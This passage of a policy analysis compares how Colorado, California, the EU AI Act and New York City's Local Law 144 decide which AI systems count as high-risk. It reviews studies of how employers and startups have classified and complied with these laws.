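Admitting that a tool is covered may make a discrimination claim more likely. Colorado's discrimination laws still apply, and complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. If an employer tells a rejected applicant that software influenced its decision, she has a reason to ask whether the software was biased, and a document that may help her prove it was involved. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a firm that is unsure whether its tool is covered to collect evidence that the tool had no influence, instead of sending the explanation just in case.

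xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge Colorado's 2024 act, before the legislature passed the new one, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The federal government has intervened in the case, which continued after the legislature repealed the 2024 act and could delay the new one. A court order now suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and the judge had not ruled by early December, according to Staney.

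A ruling on whether the law is unconstitutionally vague may not make the influence test any clearer. Courts ask whether a law gives people fair notice of what it requires and limits arbitrary enforcement. A law can meet that standard while competent lawyers still disagree about whether it covers a rota or a spreadsheet. The fair-notice ruling in the Domino's case left similar doubt about what makes a website accessible. Colorado has also replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", so a decision about the old wording would do little to clarify the new one.

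## How the EU AI Act decides what is high-risk

Article 6 of the EU AI Act defines high-risk systems by the use their provider (the act's word for a developer) intends for them. The provider has to classify a system before selling it, or before using it if the provider built it for itself. In Colorado and California, by contrast, whether the law covers a tool can depend on how carefully an employee reads each file.

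According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system's intended purpose is the one that appears in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, whatever the provider privately intended. A firm that advertises a program as a way to find the best applicants would struggle to argue that it is only a filing system, even if the manual calls it one.

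### Products and listed uses

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. Annex I of the act lists the relevant safety laws, including those on medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that only the AI Act's definition of a safety component applies, even if another safety law uses the same term.

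If the retailer's Dublin shop has a lift that uses AI to stop the doors closing on customers, that AI is a safety component. AI that only predicts which floor will be busy, so the lift can wait there, probably is not.

Article 6(2) deals with the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under this provision, a system must match a listed use, and merely operating in one of these areas is not enough. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive in its draft guidelines. Desk-booking software for employees, for example, matches none of the listed employment uses. In lending, the list covers systems that score people for loans, but not systems that only detect fraud or systems that score companies, even when the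 owner personally guarantees the loan.

Some listed uses cover more than their names suggest. The employment area includes access to self-employment, and a website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers affects who gets work, so the Commission would treat it as a recruitment system.

### The exception for systems on the list

A provider can take a system on the Annex III list out of the high-risk category by using the exception in Article 6(3). It does not apply to products that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The exception is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence decisions. A provider cannot simply argue that its system is safe, however. It must show that the system does at least one of these things:

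- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

The wording leaves it unclear whether the provider of a system that meets one condition must also show that the risk is low. The European Commission thinks that meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains, but that each condition covers only systems that do not materially influence the outcome. On this reading, a résumé scorer that had never made a mistake would still be high-risk, because accuracy is not one of the four conditions.

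A system on the act's high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the conditions for an exception. Profiling, a term the act borrows from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or prediction. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a firm's hiring decisions for inconsistencies. Such a tool would normally qualify for the exception, but it cannot if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

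The profiling rule makes many hiring cases quick to decide. A tool that scores applicants evaluates people, so its provider need not work through the four conditions. It is usually easier to determine whether a tool evaluates people than how much its output influenced a decision, which is the American test.

A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into use. The European Commission expects the document to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. Regulators can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the AI omnibus, kept both duties but reduced the information that a provider must register.

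The database may also help buyers. The Dublin retailer could look up its interview summariser and see whether the vendor had claimed the exception.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It published a draft for comment on 19 May and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Whatever the final version contains, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

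The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly because the exception limits rules that protect fundamental rights. It defines the boundary of each condition as follows.

| Condition | Qualifies for the exception | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Labels documents in a case file "useful" or "less useful" |
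| Improving finished human work | Tidies the language of a promotion report after the manager has decided | Checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns | Audits anonymised records of past hiring for inconsistencies | Works out criteria from past decisions and uses them to propose a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome for the claimant |

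Some of the examples compare similar tools that are classified differently. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications falls under the exception. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they help determine who can get the job. A tool that organises submitted CVs into a searchable database for recruiters also falls under the exception, but a tool that searches job sites for people who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist does not.

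A recruiter might get much the same names by searching a candidate database herself as from software that produces a shortlist. The distinction is reasonable, but it becomes less clear if the database's search function puts the closest matches at the top. The Commission regards ranking as more than a procedural task, so a vendor could lose the exception for such tasks by improving its search results.

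Vendors cannot avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a system into harmless parts. If one module transcribes interviews, another organises the transcripts and a third ranks the candidates, the Commission would assess the three together. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A module can keep the exception only if it is separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

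### Five tools under Article 6

The five tools from the American comparison give different results in Dublin.

The résumé ranker is high-risk because evaluating candidates is a listed use and scoring them is profiling. Careful review by a recruiter can take the same tool outside California's rules and can help a Colorado employer rebut the presumption of influence, but it does not change the tool's classification in the EU.

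The interview summariser probably qualifies for the exception if it only condenses what candidates said. The Commission's draft does not mention summarisers used in hiring, but its section on asylum exempts tools that write neutral summaries of interviews, provided they add nothing, do not judge the applicant's credibility and do not suggest an outcome. A summariser that added that a candidate seemed unsure about teamwork would fail that test. In the section on courts, however, the Commission warns that transcription software might become high-risk if it also summarised or selected the key arguments. Colorado's 2026 act and California's rules also exclude a purely factual summariser, but neither requires the vendor to register its conclusion that the tool is excluded.

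As before, the shift scheduler is high-risk if it relies on workers' behaviour. It might be high-risk even if it uses only their stated availability, because Annex III also lists systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work. The Commission counts a significant change to somebody's regular working hours as such a decision, and the scheduler might make one by cutting a worker from thirty hours a week to fifteen. A manager's check takes the scheduler outside California's rules, and its effect in Colorado is unclear. In the EU, the check could matter only to whether the scheduler makes decisions affecting the terms of work, because the Commission asks whether the manager "significantly relies" on the software's output when setting those terms.

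General chatbots are the hardest to classify. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, so a chatbot's classification depends on whether its provider intends it for that. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, particularly where they are foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes the banned use.

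If the provider properly excludes lending decisions, its duties may pass to the bank. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose, and so makes it high-risk, takes on the duties of a provider. It is unclear whether a single question from a loan officer counts as such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article. It is also unclear whether Colorado's rules cover the loan officer's chatbot, while California's do not. The rules differ more for the chatbot's maker, which has duties in Colorado only if it provided for such uses, but may have them in the EU if it failed to rule those uses out.

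A cautious chatbot maker might respond by banning customers from using it in any of the eight areas. The maker would lose little, but employers could no longer use the chatbot for tasks the Act doesn't classify as high-risk, such as scheduling interviews.

The spreadsheet formula that rejects graduates with a grade average below 3.0 is almost certainly outside the act, because it makes no inference and so is not an AI system. California's rules seem to cover it, and it is unclear whether Colorado's do. EU data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions, so the university may not be free to use the formula.

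### New dates and a narrower safety component

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

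Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the omnibus. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, but the European Parliament (2026) did not adopt its position until 16 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for the listed uses would otherwise have applied.

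In its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a law, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were both late, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without them, it has to work out for itself what adequate data governance or human oversight involves.

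The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in preparation.

The omnibus also changed the scope of the product route by redefining "safety component". According to the European Union, the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply and risked extending the high-risk category further than the risks justified. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

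This makes the Dublin lift easier to classify. Software that sends the lift to the busiest floor is meant to improve efficiency, so it does not count. But the retailer's supplier must still establish that a fault in the software could not, for example, move the lift while somebody was stepping out. That remaining question is about engineering, and a lift maker is better able to answer it than to decide what "safety function" means.

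Some other changes to scope move duties from one law to another. The omnibus takes machinery out of most of the AI Act, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify where other product laws already give the same protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. The omnibus did not alter the four conditions of the Article 6(3) exception, and its recitals contain no mention of a change to the list of uses in Annex III.

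Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before a cut-off date in the act, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Different rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. The exemption gives a vendor of résumé rankers a reason to launch before the cut-off date and then avoid redesigning its product. Vendors may replace the language model inside a ranker several times a year, but the recitals do not specify whether that counts as a significant change.

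### Width, self-assessment and delay

Critics of Article 6 complain that its list of high-risk uses is too broad, that its exception lets firms judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and that the Commission's delays caused much of the uncertainty.

The compliance vendor Modulos argues that the draft guidelines extend the high-risk category beyond what the text of Annex III first suggested, though it accepts that many support tools stay outside it. The website that ranks plumbers supports this argument. But if the Commission is right that the website is high-risk, its owner is not overcomplying by following the rules. The objection is then to the breadth of the law, which clearer guidance would not reduce.

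The list of high-risk uses treats some similar systems differently. A system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers on behalf of an employment agency is on the list, but an app that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not if she uses it herself. She could miss the same job in either case. The Commission distinguishes them because she controls the app, whereas the agency's system affects which vacancies she sees.

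Providers do grade their own systems under the EU AI Act, as critics complain. The law firm Freshfields writes that providers can "self-declare" that a listed system is not high-risk, and nobody has to approve the claim in advance. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes an executive at A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance services, who expects most providers to get this part of the act wrong. But firms also classify their own tools under Colorado's and California's laws, and the EU at least requires a written claim that regulators can find and check.

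Whether that is enough to deter weak claims depends on how often regulators check. Suppose that full compliance costs a provider €200,000 and claiming the exception costs €5,000. If a regulator reviews the claim and rejects it, the provider pays a €500,000 fine and must then comply anyway. When regulators review one claim in five, a provider with a 60% chance of qualifying expects to pay €61,000 if it claims, and a provider with a 5% chance expects to pay €138,000. Both amounts are less than the cost of compliance, so both providers will claim. When regulators review half of all claims, the amounts rise to €145,000 and €337,500, so only the provider with the stronger case will claim.

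More frequent checks of the database would not catch providers that decide their system was never on the list, because they do not have to write or register anything. Only providers that accept that their system is on the list, and then claim the exception, have to register. The European Commission suggests that software displaying an unaltered employment history may be off the list, while software that organises CVs into a searchable database is on the list but exempt. A vendor could describe many products either way, and has a good reason to choose the description that involves no paperwork.

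The complaint about delay is the best supported, since EU lawmakers blamed late standards and authorities when they moved the dates. The guidelines were due six months before the original start date, but providers got only a draft about eleven weeks before it, while Parliament and the Council were still finishing the law that would postpone the rules. A provider deciding in June 2026 whether to spend €200,000 on an interview tool had neither final guidance nor the promised standards, and could not be sure of the deadline.

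Earlier guidance would not have removed all the doubt. Lawmakers had to change the act's own definition of a safety component, and the Commission's draft guidance leaves it unclear whether the chatbot and some rotas are high-risk. The delay also postpones protection for the people the act covers, so applicants ranked by software in Dublin must wait another sixteen months for the high-risk rules.

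The Commission had proposed tying the start date of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Firms can now plan around a known deadline, but if the remaining standards are late again, the rules for the listed uses will still apply from December 2027 and providers will have to interpret them without the standards.

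## What firms have done under AI laws so far

Europe's high-risk rules and Colorado's new act do not apply yet, so the best-studied example of how firms respond to an AI law is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers to have certain hiring tools tested for bias. Employers' responses are an early test of two opposing predictions about what firms do when they are unsure whether a law covers them.

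### Two predictions

The policy writer Dean Ball made the critics' case in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025). He imagined an employer who filters résumés with ChatGPT, or who pays a social media company to promote a job opening to users its algorithms choose. He asked whether AI would then be a "substantial factor" in hiring, which would require the employer to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment. "The short answer is that we have very little idea," he wrote. Ball objected to the cost of these laws but did not predict how firms would respond to the uncertainty.

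The German initiative appliedAI helps companies adopt AI. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) assumed that a company unsure how to classify a system would tend to treat it as high-risk.

Consumer and civil rights groups tend to expect firms to avoid AI laws rather than overcomply with them. Ball reports their complaint that New York's law is too narrow, because an employer can escape it by having somebody glance at the software's recommendations. EPIC similarly warns that firms could use parts of Colorado's rules to evade responsibility. Lawyers for employers read New York's law much as its critics do. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers whose human managers keep the predominant role in decisions "can properly note that they are not covered".

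### What New York's law covers

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law defines such a tool as one that produces a score, classification or recommendation used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

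The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then narrowed that phrase by rule. It covers only an employer who does one of these things:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions

Most of the five tools from the earlier comparison are easy to classify under this definition. The résumé ranker is covered if a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the rest unread. The shift scheduler and the loan officer's chatbot are not covered, because neither screens people for a job or promotion. The spreadsheet formula is not covered because the rule applies only if a computer chooses at least some of the inputs and their weights. The interview summariser is probably not covered either, if it gives no score, label or recommendation.

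In the harder cases, whether the law covers the software depends on how the employer describes its own process. Suppose a retailer's software score counts for 30% of an applicant's total, an interview for 25%, experience for 25% and a skills test for 20%. The score has the largest weight, so the law covers the software. If the retailer combines the other three into a single "recruiter's assessment" that counts for 70%, the score no longer has the largest weight, although no applicant's total has changed. The rule does not define "criterion", so the retailer could argue that the law no longer covers the software.

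New York's definition is narrow and, for most tools, fairly clear. The main uncertainty is how much weight an employer gives a tool's output, which usually only the employer knows. The law is therefore a better test of what happens when firms judge their own coverage than of what vague wording does.

### Looking for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices in late 2023 as a job applicant might. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

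"Null Compliance", a 2024 study of 391 employers under New York City's Local Law 144, found 18 bias audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues decline to call these figures mass evasion, despite appearances. They list seven reasons an employer might appear silent, and these have quite different legal meanings.

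| Why the students found nothing | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Nothing to comply with |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Undercompliance, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Depends on whether it is right |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Undercompliance, if it is already using the tool |
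| It had an audit done and chose not to publish it | Undercompliance, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Lawful, but does not explain a missing audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly lawful |

The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. If 10% did, about half of those had posted an audit, but if 60% did, only about 9% had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can count the firms that comply but not those that break the law.

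Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The replies were inconclusive. All 23 may have been right, since an employer that uses no screening software has no obligations under the law, and an employer that had knowingly ignored the law would have had little reason to reply.

Two employers came closer to overcompliance. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not a covered tool. If that was right, the law did not require the audit, and the employer may have done it because it cost less than a dispute. The other stopped using automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply, but still used them elsewhere. That may have been defensive, or the audits may have cost more than the tools were worth for those jobs.

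### Audits that employers kept private

The published audits suggest that some employers knew the law applied and still did not follow it. An audit reports "impact ratios", which compare how often the software favours different groups. If the software passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although New York's law sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8, possibly because some employers with lower ratios did not publish their audits.

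Good software could explain that, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. One New York employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking.

New York's law requires employers to publish the ratios from their audits but gives them no protection when they do. A bad ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Employers therefore have a reason to stay silent even if the law's scope is clear. Those who kept their audits private had already paid to have their tools tested as covered systems, so a clearer definition would not have changed their decision.

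Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that the law was falling far short of its goals and that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. The students' experience supports this. They often found nothing within the half hour, and several of the notices they thought they had found were statements that the employer did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone. An employer that doesn't rely on a tool alone may still be covered, because the rule also applies when the tool's score has the largest weight.

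### Enforcement and the compliance threshold

New York has done little to catch employers who stay silent. In June 2025 Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, whose department enforces the law, told the city council that the department had received few complaints. She added that it was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

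The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors phoned test complaints in to the city's helpline, and most of these never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department reviewed 32 companies and found almost nothing wrong. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence and the quality of the data. The department knew of all 32 companies because they had published audits. The review could therefore find faults at firms that accepted that the law applied to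 them, but could not identify firms that had wrongly decided it did not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways to find violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm works on these audits, so it benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

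The results fit the yes-or-no model of compliance, in which a firm weighs the cost of complying against the expected penalty. New York fines firms up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Each missing notice to a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could owe more.

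Suppose an audit and the notices cost $20,000 (an invented figure) and a violator would pay the full $547,500. An employer certain that the law covered its tool would still save money by ignoring the law if its chance of being caught were below about 3.7%. If its lawyer thought that publishing the audit would add $50,000 to the expected cost of discrimination claims, that threshold would rise to about 13%. If the employer had only an even chance of being covered, either threshold would double. The real chance of being caught was probably well below all of these thresholds, because there were few complaints and the department rarely looked for violations itself.

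New York's experience is therefore weak evidence of what firms would do under a similar definition and serious enforcement. DLA Piper now advises employers to prepare for a stricter approach. If the city becomes stricter without changing the definition, researchers could see which firms respond. More audits of software that plainly ranks applicants would suggest that the law was reaching the right tools, while more audits with disclaimers would suggest that firms were also auditing other tools out of fear.

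### How people classify systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so European studies can show only how people classify AI systems, not what firms do. In its 2023 review of 106 AI systems used in ordinary business functions, appliedAI classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42.

The share of unclear systems varied by business function. In human resources, nine of ten systems were clearly high-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear, while in marketing only one of fourteen was. Some of the doubt came from particular words. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether a private company that is legally required to check for fraud is working "on behalf of" the police.

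If firms chose the high-risk category whenever they were unsure, they would treat 61 of the 106 systems in appliedAI's review as high-risk. Based on its discussions with European institutions, appliedAI thought most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower category. On those assumptions, firms might apply the law's heaviest duties to perhaps two or three times as many systems as lawmakers intended. But the review was based on drafts of the law, and it assumed firms would respond cautiously without observing any that did.

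A larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final text to classify 628 German startups in 2026 by each startup's riskiest product. Reviewers could not classify 69, or 11%, often because the public descriptions lacked details. They judged 142 of the remaining 559, about a quarter, to be high-risk.

The Institute compares this quarter of startups with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the Commission's figure was too low for these startups. But the Commission counted applications, whereas the Institute classified each company by its riskiest application, and the startups had about four each. If the risks of a company's applications were unrelated, a quarter of the companies would be high-risk if about 7% of applications were. The risks are probably related, which would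 make the share of applications higher. The study also ignored the Article 6(3) exception, which will take some listed systems out of the high-risk category.

The study's most useful finding about overcompliance is that its software wrongly labelled 55 of 197 startups high-risk but missed none that the human reviewers considered high-risk. Five language models voted on each product, and two people then checked the answers. They judged most of the 55 to be low-risk. The reviewers had seen the software's answers first, so they may have let some of its mistakes through.

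A startup that trusted such a tool would tend to do more than the law requires. Studies for the Commission's impact assessment estimated that complying for one product would cost a firm of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. If all 55 startups had followed the software without checking, they would have spent between €12 million and €18 million on duties that did not apply to them, or given up their products. None is known to have followed it without checking.

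Other automated classifiers err in both directions. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a tool that missed 12% of the high-risk scenarios, while 18% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were not. AI assistants can also make the law seem broader than it is by leaving out its limits. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested assistants on the act, and the judge faulted one answer for telling a firm to keep logs for at least six months without explaining that systems outside the high-risk category do not need them.

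People find the classification difficult too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one very large company a web tool that led them through the act's questions about their own AI systems. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using it unaided. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether existing product safety law requires an outside assessment, and answering it requires knowing the details of some 20 separate laws.

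Some participants misread the list of prohibited practices because they considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which makes harmless systems look forbidden. The compliance experts in *ExploreGen* (2024), which tested a tool for imagining uses of AI, also seem to have judged uses by how dangerous they felt. Two of three wanted to label one use high-risk because a malfunction could endanger lives. But participants rejected that label for a system that helps police identify suspects in video footage, which the study had classified as high-risk.

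Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty but not how often people got the answer wrong. They also collected their data before the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which may have since cleared up some of the confusion. The German startup study, also finished before the guidelines, distinguished rotas based on predicted customer numbers from those based on workers' characteristics. The Commission later made a similar distinction, which suggests that careful readers could work out some of the boundaries without the guidelines.

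### What managers say they would do

The clearest experiment on whether regulation makes firms give up AI predates ChatGPT. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand American managers and told randomly chosen groups about different kinds of AI regulation. One group read about a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Others read about the agency that regulates their industry, about existing laws on injury, employment and civil rights, or about data privacy law.

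The managers then estimated how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would use AI for in the following year, and the average was about 3.4. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, by the same researchers, reports that all four kinds of information lowered the number. The trade-off between concern about ethics and willingness to adopt AI was stronger in smaller firms, and it appeared in health care and retail but not in the car and transport industries.

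Managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. On average they gave about 15% to strategy, and three of the four messages raised that share by two to three percentage points. Most of the increase came out of the shares for training staff to use AI and buying AI products from other companies. Managers who had read about regulation also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical or other workers.

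The message about existing law also lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI, even though it described duties they already had. A reminder of legal risk was enough to discourage them, which fits the view that firms retreat when they feel exposed. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of vagueness, because the messages differed in which laws they described, not in how clear those laws were. To test the claim about scope, researchers would have to show managers the same duties with a clear boundary and with an unclear one.

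The experiment also measured intentions, which managers can easily change. Managers became more concerned about safety after reading any of the four messages, so some of the caution may have been worthwhile. A retailer that delays a biased ranker because its manager now worries about bias is doing what lawmakers would want. Larsen and Lee (2022), in *AI Ethics Regulation and Firm Implications*, advise businesses to adopt stronger audits before any law requires them, partly to reduce managers' uncertainty.

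### Spending and withdrawn products

Most figures people quote for the cost of AI laws are forecasts. Ball relied on an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that the EU act would usually add 5% to 15% to a firm's spending on AI, and up to 17% in some cases. Such forecasts cannot show how many firms comply without needing to, and neither can opinion surveys, such as the one of 885 American executives described in Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*.

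The German startup study found no effect on investment. High-risk startups had raised an average of about €7.2 million, compared with about €5.7 million for low-risk ones. However, the funding data date from July 2024, the month before the act came into force, so its costs had hardly begun to affect investors.

Firms have sometimes blamed unclear rules when holding back products. In 2024 Meta kept a version of its Llama models that handles images out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple delayed its AI features there. Meta's dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so neither case shows a firm retreating from the AI Act. Both companies were also arguing with regulators at the time and stood to gain if European customers blamed the rules for the missing products. Apple released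 its features in the EU the following year.

appliedAI's 2023 review mentions a more direct effect. Vendors had told it that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk, long before the act applied. This is second-hand evidence from sellers explaining lost sales, but it concerns the right law and the right kind of doubt.

Researchers have observed only two possible cases of firms overcomplying with AI laws, both in New York. One is the audit with a disclaimer, and the other is the employer that stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. Researchers have measured whether managers would be willing to give up AI, but not whether they have done so. Blanket compliance, in which firms treat most doubtful systems as covered, has been predicted but not observed. The evidence of undercompliance is stronger, though much of it comes from interviews with auditors and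 from violations that the city has not confirmed.

Colorado may provide the next evidence, if the court lets its act take effect. Notices there are so easy to post that counting them will show little. Researchers would have to find out which tools each employer left off its notice, and why.

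## Writing a definition that sends effort to the riskiest systems

A definition that sends effort to dangerous tools has to identify the right tools and be easy to apply, and these aims often conflict. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements. A definition should not include cases that need no regulation or exclude cases that do. It should be precise, so that people can tell whether a case falls under it, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practicable, so that firms can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

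Schuett derives the first four requirements from higher legal principles such as proportionality and legal certainty, but treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice. In the United States, a law can be void if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". A legislature that gives up flexibility will therefore have to amend its law, but a court may strike the law down if it lacks precision. The Domino's ruling on website accessibility suggests that American courts tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about what a law requires before striking it down.

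Schuett mainly objects to legislators using the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) reviewed 100 legal definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would count a sundial as AI, presumably because a sundial turns an input into useful information. Another third did not define the term.

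Schuett would instead define scope by how a system is made, what it is used for, or what it can do. He scores each kind of definition against his requirements, and says the scoring is subjective.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technique, such as supervised learning | Application, such as facial recognition | Capability, such as deciding without a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids covering too much | No | No | Yes | No |
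| Avoids covering too little | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No single element of a definition avoids covering too little, so Schuett recommends combining elements, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Each added element narrows the law, which excludes harmless systems but also some harmful ones. Naming a technique also gives vendors a reason to switch to another.

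The ratings in the capability column look too generous. Schuett gives automated decision-making as an example of a capability and thinks that many capabilities are either present or absent. But Colorado and California have both struggled to define when a person has really taken part in a decision. Whether the software changed the result is the test closest to the harm, but it is also among the least practicable, because a recruiter may not know the answer.

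### Listing what is in and what is out

A closed list of areas of life removes the most doubt for the least money. CIPL's *Automated Decisionmaking and Profiling (ADM) Requirements in U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2024), from a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, reports that most state privacy laws use a standard similar to the GDPR's, "legal or similarly significant effects". These laws define the standard by a list that includes lending, housing, insurance, education, employment and health care. A firm that sells concert tickets can see that it is not covered. Without the list, it would have to work out whether being refused a ticket is "similarly significant".

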